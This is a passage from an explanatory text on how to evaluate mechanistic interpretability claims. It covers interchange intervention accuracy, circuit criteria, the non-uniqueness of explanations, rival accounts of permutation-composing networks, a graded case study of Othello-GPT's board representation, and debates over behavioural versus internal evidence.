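| What the network uses from L | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 9, 5) |
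|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 16 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 11 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 9 |
| *b* alone | 9 | 13 |
| *c* alone | 9 | 8 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 18 |
| nothing | 6 | 6 |

Testers therefore use many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's output) / (all pairs tested)

Like a probe's accuracy, this number needs a baseline. With digits from 0 to 9, two random inputs have the same *a* + *b* about 7% of the time. Swapping the sum should change nothing in those cases, so even a location that the network ignores would score about 7%. For a yes/no task, the baseline may be 50%.

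*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right output for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs but still fails the test. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, and testing each on all 16 ordered pairs of inputs takes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 26/32, or 81.25%.

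As with patching in the Maxi stories, even a perfect IIA doesn't show whether L holds the sum or just the two numbers, which a later layer adds. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examines this question separately in a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. It compares five hypotheses about each layer: the model has added nothing yet, has added one of the three possible pairs, or has added all three numbers. If the model has added nothing yet, a tester should be able to swap each number separately.

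An average can also hide where an algorithm fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) groups inputs by whether swaps between them work as predicted, then trains a classifier to recognise the groups. An IIA of 80% on the addition task might combine near-perfect agreement when *a* + *b* is below 10 with frequent failures otherwise. The algorithm would then describe only part of what the network does, and the tester could look for a separate step that handles carrying.

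### Finding a circuit

Causal abstraction requires researchers to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, but circuit discovery lets them start from the network itself. They treat the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They choose a task and a measure of performance, patch or ablate each node or edge to see how much it matters, and keep the important ones before trying to work out what they do. They cannot test every combination, because the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone form 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets.

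The direction of patching affects which components it identifies. If a model needs two attention heads together to produce the answer, corrupting either one breaks the answer, so both appear important, but restoring just one in a corrupted run may not recover it. If either head is enough on its own, corrupting one at a time would miss both, while restoring either one can recover the answer.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which identified the GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, introduced three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, K any set of components from C, and F(X) the performance when only the components in X work normally. The backslash means "without".

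- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs like the model, so F(C) ≈ F(M).
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model respond alike to damage, so F(C \ K) ≈ F(M \ K) for every K.
- **Minimality:** every component *v* in the circuit matters in some situation. There must be some K, not containing *v*, for which removing *v* as well makes a large difference to F(C \ K).

Suppose that heads A and B can each copy the right name into the answer. A circuit containing only A is faithful but not complete, because removing A stops the circuit from working while the full model still has B. The circuit {A, B} is both faithful and complete. Removing only A from it makes no difference, so a check that removes one head at a time would suggest that A is unnecessary. But A meets the minimality criterion, because removing it after B has been removed destroys the behaviour.

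Real circuits often satisfy these criteria only partly. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how models learn labels from examples in the prompt. A set of 79 attention heads preserved about 60% of the model's margin, while a random set of similar size did about as badly as no heads. An enlarged set of 189 heads did better than the whole model. The heads outside that set must have been lowering the model's performance, so the set is not a faithful copy of the model. The paper also acknowledges that its account does not meet the minimality expected of a sparse circuit.

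Faithfulness is usually averaged over many prompts, and scores for single prompts are hard to interpret. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that the score for one prompt can rise and fall repeatedly as the circuit grows, and that a poor score usually does not mean an important edge is missing. As with the GPT-2 circuit, the score depends on the type of ablation. A circuit could also satisfy all three criteria without anyone knowing what its parts compute.

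### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such criteria identify a single explanation. They chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to label every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

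It is easy to see how one neuron can get several labels. Suppose that a neuron simply adds the two inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | "High" means above 0.5 | "High" means above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is an OR gate with the lower threshold and an AND gate with the higher one, and both descriptions fit every input.

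The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. The reduction may have occurred because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In the example above, "the neuron adds its inputs" is a better description than either gate and explains why both fit, but the search allowed only logic gates. XOR also has just four inputs (apart from some added noise), so there is little evidence to separate the candidates. A language model has far more inputs, but also far more components. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes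 handwritten zeros from ones, so a perfect score does not show that an explanation is the only one. We don't know how many serious rivals a typical explanation of a language model has.

### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

A variable may correspond to a direction in the activations instead of particular entries. Researchers therefore often train a map that transforms the activation before the swap, and they reverse it afterwards. The map is usually a rotation, which assumes that the network represents the variable linearly, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear representation.

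Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. Their proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. A complicated enough map can then identify the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and insert an activation that produces it. The network would agree perfectly with the algorithm, but only because the map had computed the algorithm's answers.

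Their experiments went further by including networks that could not do the task. They used sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. Pythia models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% when the map was flexible. With the most complex map, a 410-million-parameter model scored near 100% throughout training, although it began to learn the task only around step 3,000. With rotations, it came close to 100% only when fully trained.

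Powerful probes have the same problem, and one of the same remedies helps. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible map on names it had not seen in training, its IIA was low, because the map had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule. Testers should report IIA on new kinds of input and on networks with random weights. They should also start with a linear map, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Small recurrent networks do, however, so a failed linear search does not rule the algorithm out.

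### Two accounts of how a network combines permutations

Researchers can disagree about a mechanism even when they study the same kind of network closely. Two research teams reverse-engineered networks with a single hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations of five items, and they came to different conclusions about the mechanism. A permutation is a reordering of a list, and applying two in succession gives another permutation. Five items have 120 permutations, so the network has to get 14,400 pairs right.

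*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can write each permutation *a* as a matrix ρ(*a*), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. (They call this a "representation", which is unrelated to Harding's sense.) On this account, the network computes ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*) and compares the result with every possible answer *c*:

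score(*c*) = tr(ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹))

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when *c* is the correct answer, because the two matrices then cancel.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that neurons sort the permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that put item 5 first. Each neuron adds a number for the left permutation to a number for the right, and the two cancel if and only if the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset. One neuron might indicate whether item 5 comes first, and another whether item 2 comes third. Together, 25 such indications identify the answer. Stander and colleagues tested their account with causal experiments, and reported that it took extensive effort to work out why the earlier study had reached a different conclusion.

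In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both studies had missed. The networks learn a small set of vectors, and the matrices from the first account shuffle these vectors among themselves, which connects the matrices to the cosets.

Wu and colleagues also tested each explanation by turning it into a program that takes the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. Trying all 14,400 pairs would also give a guarantee, but a good explanation should make the calculation faster. A wrong explanation makes the guarantee weaker but never false. The new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, three times faster than trying every pair, but gave no such guarantee for the rest. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. This "compact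 proof" is a stricter test than agreement on a sample of swaps because it has to account for every input. So far, the method has worked only on very small networks.

### Too little evidence or too many causes

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every rival. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal a difference, but a magnet will. The available tests therefore determine what a researcher can identify, and some tests can only narrow the answer down to a group of explanations.

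*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons for this. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, at most one of which may be right. This mainly affects probes and other predictive methods, though the flexible alignment maps show that it can affect interventions too. Researchers can reduce it by restricting the explanations they allow, for example to linear maps. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using linguistic theory to decide which maps are acceptable in studies of language.

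A behaviour is overdetermined when the network contains several pathways that are each enough to produce it, such as heads A and B. Two researchers who each find one of these heads are both right, unless they claim to have found the only mechanism. Ablating A and B separately and together would settle their disagreement by showing that either head is sufficient. Collecting more data of the same kind would not settle it.

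Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve either problem. Méloux and colleagues found that doing so still left more than one explanation for their networks, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

It helps to measure how different the rivals are. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeats the search for a circuit on resampled data and compares the results:

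overlap = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 11%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the same measure to define "strong" non-uniqueness, in which two faithful circuits have little in common. Circuits with low overlap can still carry out the same algorithm. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training, and in larger models, while the components that carry it out change. If competing circuits use different heads to carry out the same algorithm, the claim should be about the algorithm.

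### Stating assumptions and sharing criticism

Lin and Liu argue that researchers often treat a good score as proof of a mechanism. A circuit's high faithfulness score shows what happened during an intervention. To conclude that the circuit is the mechanism, researchers also have to assume that the circuit includes every relevant pathway and that the intervention did not activate a dormant one.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that five presented a score as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, while three more did so partly. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished the score from causal support. None of the ten included a test that could have refuted its assumptions, although three examined how sensitive their results were. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the results are not estimates for the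 whole field.

The larger audit covered 30 papers, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on the rule for settling disagreements. They found no section on assumptions in any of the 30, but they couldn't have told from an abstract whether the paper had one.

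Lin and Liu's recommendation does not depend on these numbers. They want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy supporting it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would follow if they were false. For the GPT-2 circuit, this would have meant stating the assumption that no parallel pathway exists and then searching for one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want better standards for judging explanations. Their paper *Evaluating explanations* draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list the virtues of a good explanation, and recommends a clearer definition of simplicity. They consider compact proofs promising because the proofs reflect many of these virtues. Jaburi also worked on the compact proofs for permutations. A list of virtues can show what an explanation lacks, but researchers may still disagree about how to weigh simplicity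 against accuracy.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a shared platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms after publication. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Over time, the community would turn good practice into guidelines. The paper's main example is the dispute about permutations, in which both accounts had passed peer review. A platform could have drawn attention to the conflict sooner, but resolving it took a new mathematical discovery. The platform would probably help more with ordinary problems, such as a circuit that works for only one type of ablation.

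### Does the explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that researchers could similarly judge an explanation by whether it helps them predict and control a network. Some researchers defended interchange interventions this way when critics pointed out that patching can activate dormant pathways, arguing that the resulting explanation still predicts the intervention's effects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, but requires explanations to generalise to new interventions and come with estimates of uncertainty.

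This reply works when the rival explanations make the same predictions about everything the user needs to know. An engineer who wants to change a model's answer can use head A without knowing about head B, if the change works reliably on new prompts. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting A needs to know about B, because the behaviour would continue without A. The two mechanical theories make the same predictions for every possible experiment, whereas rival circuit explanations usually do so only for the inputs and interventions that someone has tried.

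A pragmatic claim has to include the purpose of the explanation, and the tester has to check the explanation under the conditions in which people will use it. If two explanations predict different results under those conditions, the tester can run an experiment to choose between them. Otherwise, the user can work with either, but the report should not call either one *the* mechanism.

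## The board in Othello-GPT, graded from start to finish

Researchers have published evidence on all five questions for one small model, Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The claim that it represents the board is unusually convenient to grade, because the rules fix the true position after every move.

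### The network and the claim

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter squares all over the board.

Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token (the four central squares start out occupied). Nothing in the tokens indicates that C4 is next to B4. The network has 8 layers, activations with 512 entries and about 25 million parameters. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. Both had to predict the next move without a picture or description of the board.

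For the version trained on random games, which is the one meant by "Othello-GPT" below, a claim that a test can refute might read:

> Given the moves of a legal game, Othello-GPT represents each square as empty, occupied by a disc of the player to move ("mine"), or occupied by an opponent's disc ("yours"). The representation is in the residual stream from the middle layers onwards, and later layers use it to pick legal moves.

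The original claim had "black" and "white" in place of "mine" and "yours", a difference that turned out to matter.

### Legal play

On games outside the training data, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain the low error rate, because it was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and retrained the network.

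Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test, because it ignores the probability the model gives to all other moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability of every illegal move over 1,000 games. The total grew as the games went on and reached 7.1% at move 58. Sampling moves from the model will therefore produce illegal moves more often than 0.01% of the time, especially near the end of a game.

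The 2024 tests by Vafa and colleagues, which compare different histories that lead to the same state, give different results for the two versions of the network. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, the championship version accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games when a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. The version trained on random games has neither problem.

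Cao and colleagues infer that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and have a board that probes decode almost perfectly, while merely memorising patterns in its sequences. The championship version is a poor example because, in the original experiments, one in twenty of its top predictions was illegal and the best probe misread 9.4% of its squares. It also had about 180 times fewer training games than the synthetic version, so its incoherence may come from too little data as much as from the way experts play.

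### A failed probe and a change of labels

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later used "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead. These are the error rates in the best layer for each probe:

| Probe and labels | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
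|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | 0.4% |

Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. Even a probe on the untrained network does much better, because the list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied. A probe that used only this information and guessed the colours would be wrong on half the occupied squares, or about 24% of all squares. The linear probes for black and white hardly improved on that figure, so they had recovered little information about colour. Since non-linear probes did much better, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

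A little algebra shows what had gone wrong. For an occupied square, let *c* be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let *t* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. Whether the disc is "mine" (1) or "yours" (−1) is then

*m* = *c* × *t*, and therefore *c* = *m* × *t*

If the activations have one direction for *m* and another for *t*, a linear probe can read either but not their product, which gives the disc's colour. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so the *m* direction alone doesn't track colour over a whole game. A non-linear probe can multiply *m* by *t*, so, as in the Maxi example, the probe itself may have computed the answer.

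A failed linear probe therefore showed only that the activations lacked a direction for the property the researchers had named. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". People describe a board by its colours, but which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. When a non-linear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, a linear probe may still work with another description of the same facts. Here, training separate probes for black's turns and white's turns would have exposed the problem, because within each group the same colour always belongs to the player about to move. The fine-tuning test that Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2025 avoids this difficulty because it depends only on whether two games have reached the same state, not on how anyone labels that state.

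The baseline for the new result is weak. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on a randomly initialised network was right only 34% to 37% of the time, but always answering "empty" would be right more often. The non-linear probe on the untrained network is a stronger comparison. It could have combined *m* and *t* if both had been easy to read there, but it still misread a quarter of the squares.

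Similar results hold for other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical accuracies, and its linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer transformer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board.

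### Editing one square

To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the non-linear probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They made the edit at the latest move and repeated it in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers could otherwise use unedited information. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with an equal number of the model's most likely moves, and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. Nanda and colleagues ran the same test by simply adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations.

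| Change to the board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A disc changes colour (non-linear probe) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| A disc changes colour (added direction) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| A disc disappears (added direction) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The results on unreachable boards are the most persuasive, since those boards cannot have appeared in the model's training data. The experiments used no edit as the baseline, but random edits of the same size would have been a stricter control. This matters less here than it would for a yes-or-no answer, because random damage is very unlikely to produce exactly the moves that are legal on one particular altered board. The size of the edits is a more serious concern. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) replicated the method on variants of the game in *MetaOthello* and noted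 that editing all eight layers may be a stronger intervention than necessary. The experiments show that the encoded board can control the moves, but not how much the model depends on it in ordinary play.

Evidence suggests that Othello-GPT does not always depend on its internal board representation to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the board first became fully correct with the layer at which the predicted moves did. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, few squares are left and most of them are legal, so simple cues may be enough to predict the moves. Edits to the board representation still worked in late positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to have more than one way to predict moves.

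Deleting the board from the activations would test more directly whether the model needs it. In an appendix to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the researchers removed the directions that a probe used after layer 5, then trained a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and they concluded that the board has only one representation. The result rules out a second linear copy in that layer, but not a non-linear one. The 33% is puzzling, since a probe that always answered "empty" should score higher unless the accuracy is an average over the three classes. The researchers didn't measure the effect on the model's moves, so this experiment cannot show that the moves require the board.

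### What the directions stand for

Successful edits do not show that "the board" is the right label for what the activations hold, because other descriptions may agree with it in every legal game. For example, the activations might hold a summary of the moves so far that happens to determine the board. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, so the same moves can lead to a different board than in standard Othello. Linear probes recovered the correct board for each game, so the networks had learned the consequences of their own game's flipping rule.

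The label "empty" has a closer alternative, "not yet played", and the two coincide in Othello because discs never leave the board. Nanda and colleagues found that the vector first-layer attention heads write for a move points almost directly opposite the "empty" direction for that square (the average cosine similarity is −0.86). Othello-GPT probably just records which tokens have occurred. In another of Chawla and colleagues' variants, players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them, so a square can become empty again. Probes could identify the empty squares there too, which suggests that a transformer learns whether a square is currently empty when the game requires it.

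The code is not tied to particular tokens either. Chawla and colleagues trained one network on both ordinary Othello and the same game with the tokens shuffled. The probe directions for the two notations had a cosine similarity of only 0.03, but rotating one set raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. They then fitted a single rotation to the activations themselves. Applying this rotation at any layer but the last while the network read an ordinary game made it predict the right moves in the shuffled notation.

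Harding's third criterion requires that the representation can be wrong. Editing the model's internal board satisfies it, because the model then makes moves that are legal on the edited board, which does not match the game. It is less clear whether the model's natural mistakes also satisfy it. Late in the game, probe accuracy falls and the probability of illegal moves rises, as expected if errors about the board caused errors in play. A tester could check this by taking positions where the probe misreads a square and seeing whether the model's illegal moves would be legal on the board as the probe reads it.

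### Many rules for particular squares

The model detects empty squares with a simple mechanism. A probe separates empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention heads and 98.9% after them. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" coding. Nanda and colleagues also found directions for the discs that the latest move flipped. When they subtracted one of these directions, the model predicted moves roughly as if the disc had not flipped, with 0.49 errors per position compared with 1.69 without the edit.

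The colours are harder to explain. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron from earlier work that appears to shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule applies only to these squares and does not depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it. Findings like this led some researchers to argue that Othello-GPT has learned a large collection of local heuristics rather than the compact algorithm people associate with a world model.

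To see how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, with at most four successive questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then chose two patterns of discs that each make the same move legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and ablated the neurons that responded to one of them. This lowered the move's probability by 5.7 percentage points when that pattern made it legal, and by 3.1 points when the other pattern did.

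The paper's abstract describes the effect as 5 to 10 times stronger than in the control, but that ratio holds only for stricter measures. Outside the central 16 squares, for instance, the move fell below 1% of its original probability in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the controls. The move kept at least 1% of its original probability in most targeted cases, so the ablated neurons are only part of the mechanism. Singh and colleagues also cite work on circuits that carry flips across several moves and do not follow rules of this kind.

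A collection of local rules mostly doesn't count against the claim that the model represents the board, because it concerns how the model computes and uses the board, not whether it does. The decision trees take the state of the squares as their input, and they worked about as well when the researchers used the model's own encoded board instead of the true one. Updating the board one move at a time would take up to 60 steps, as Nanda and colleagues point out, and this network has 8 layers, so it has to apply many rules in parallel. But the local rules do give a reason to expect mistakes in rare positions that no rule covers well, and they count against describing the model as running the rules of Othello as a person would write them.

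The most complete circuit found so far is one that a network uses to choose between two sets of rules. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on ordinary Othello mixed with the variant that flips fewer discs, and traced the choice to the MLP in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5 and the MLP after it. In positions that could belong to either game, they looked at moves that only one game allows. Of the probability the network gave to these moves, 48% normally went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit raised this to 68% or cut it to 1%, while steering the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect. Ablating the circuit made moves that are legal only in the wrong game about 100 times more likely, but it hardly reduced legal play overall, so a test that averaged over all positions could easily have missed the effect.

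### From "encodes the board" to "has a world model"

Much of the disagreement about Othello-GPT is over the phrase "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, who all worked on the original study, propose a precise definition. Let *w* be a game in progress, α(*w*) the list of its moves, *f* the part of the network up to some layer, and φ(*w*) the true board. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, for which

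*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

to a good approximation. This is close to saying that the board is decodable, so they add further conditions to exclude trivial cases:

| Condition | What it requires | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function gets the board from the input | Met for "mine" and "yours", but not for empty squares |
| Emergent | No simple function gets the board from the output | Met, since different boards can have the same legal moves |
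| Causal | The encoded board determines some aspect of the output | Met closely in the editing experiments |
| Causally complete | The encoded board determines the whole output | Doubtful, given the shortcuts late in the game |

Othello-GPT has a world model by this definition, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that the network also relies on brittle heuristics, so the world model explains only part of its behaviour. They also allow for "local" world models, which work only in some situations. The definition deliberately leaves out the ability to simulate the results of actions, and it does not require good behaviour. A look-up table that always gave the right answer would not qualify.

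Someone who expects a world model to support new tasks will reach a different conclusion. The Othello models that Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on new tasks tended to confuse boards with the same legal next moves. As with the planetary orbits, the fine-tuning may have been too brief to use the information in the activations. The original task also trained the model to predict legal moves, so its last layers may hold little other information. In either case, the model could still encode the board in a way that may be of limited use outside the original task.

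In a stronger sense, a "world model" would also include the rules by which the board changes. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move (playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and playing out of turn). They also detected illegal moves without labels, using how far the activation shifts between one move and the next, but this worked only moderately well (an AUC of 0.68, or 0.75 with the best sparse autoencoder). They have not yet tested whether changing these activations makes the model break a rule, so the evidence shows only that violations can be decoded from the activations.

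Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of Othello-GPT, which grades the evidence "causally suggestive", needs revising. It credits Li and colleagues with finding a linear representation, although their linear probes failed. Singh and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues have since begun to provide the kinds of evidence it lists as missing. The last column below gives the strongest claim the evidence supports for each question.

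| Question | Main evidence | Main weakness | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it behave as if it had the board? | 0.01% illegal top predictions, and 0.02% when a quarter of the openings were missing from training | Illegal moves take up to 7.1% of the probability late in the game | Othello-GPT nearly always ranks a legal move first, even after an opening it has never seen. |
| Is the board in the activations? | Linear probes with 99.6% accuracy, and similar results in other networks | No good untrained baseline for the "mine" and "yours" labels | The state of each square, relative to the player to move, is linearly decodable from the middle layers onwards. |
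| Does the model use it? | Edits to one square cut errors from about 2.7 to 0.1, even on unreachable boards | Large edits across many layers, and no test of how deleting the board affects the moves | Changing the encoded state of a square makes the model predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. |
| Does the label fit? | Probes and edits also work in variants with other rules or shuffled tokens | "Empty" may mean only "not yet played", and nobody has traced natural errors to a misread board | The directions stand for whose disc is on a square, and for whether anyone has played there. |
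| By what mechanism? | Compact rules describe 913 of 2,048 neurons in layer 5, and ablating them has a targeted effect | Most of the affected moves survive the ablation | Many neurons respond to local patterns on the board and help to predict the moves that those patterns make legal. |

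## Weighing behavioural evidence against internal evidence

In Othello-GPT, the behavioural and internal evidence mostly agree. Evaluators of larger models often have plenty of one kind and little of the other, or results that conflict, so they must decide how much weight to give each. Most published scales rank interventions above test scores. Several philosophers and computer scientists want behaviour to count for more, partly because they are trying to answer different questions.

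### The case for looking inside

*Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) responds to Microsoft researchers who gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological tests and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes a false-belief test, we rarely wonder whether the child is just a sophisticated mimic, and Grzankowski argues that background knowledge justifies this. We know from evolutionary biology and brain research that children's brains resemble adults' brains in many relevant ways, and even crows' brains share some of these similarities. We have no such knowledge about a language model, which learned from a vast amount of internet text and runs on silicon. A test that is good enough for children may therefore be inadequate for a model.

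Grzankowski also argues that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. Clever Hans, a horse, tapped his hoof fourteen times when asked for 7 × 2, but he was reading unintentional cues from his handler. Language models might likewise give correct answers without intelligence, and studying their activations and weights could show whether they do.

Clever Hans is an awkward example for this argument because the psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed the trick in 1907 without looking inside the horse. He changed the test and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight.

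### The case for behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods of mapping internal states to beliefs, desires and intentions are "too fragile". Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and act on this throughout the trial, without believing it. What a model merely accepts could also guide its output and be fairly coherent, so it might meet many of the conditions for a belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances, since beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while what people accept depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on true and false sentences is too crude to detect this difference.

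Friedman and Duede want researchers to start with behaviour, observed under varied prompts, system instructions, tools and conversation histories. They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field, and researchers had studied their responses using signals that covered the whole fish. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals mostly came from other fish, whereas prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

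This is a better argument for choosing internal experiments carefully than for ranking them lower. The researchers learned which signals to apply by observing behaviour, but they still had to study the nervous system to find the mechanism. A tester could also read a model's activations while changing the stakes. If the reading along the supposed belief direction changed when only the stakes did, "acceptance" would be the better label. Friedman and Duede themselves expect important results from interpretability, though they don't expect it to provide the largest part of the explanation.

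Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, point out that two negotiators can win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They want tests that reveal how an AI agent reached a result, and they see such tests as complementary to interpretability. In one of their examples, from research on walking robots, a simple controller that ignored its sensors did about as well on standard benchmarks as more complex ones trained by trial and error. When the sensors became noisy, the trained controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working. A well-chosen disturbance can therefore reveal a difference in process that standard benchmark scores don't show.

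Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues against a more extreme position, that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless the system has some theoretically important feature. One such feature is symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. On Rushing's reconstruction, people who hold this position also accept three further claims:

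- In systems with the feature, a pass supports the ability.
- In systems without it, a failure counts against the ability.
- A system that passes is more likely to have the ability if it has the feature.

It follows that a pass makes the ability more likely both in systems with the feature and in systems without it. The position requires the ability's overall probability to stay the same, so a pass would have to make the feature less likely. A rubbish bin that fails to answer our questions would then become more likely to have symbol grounding, and a student who answers them would become less likely to have it. These results are absurd, so behaviour must be some evidence of the ability.

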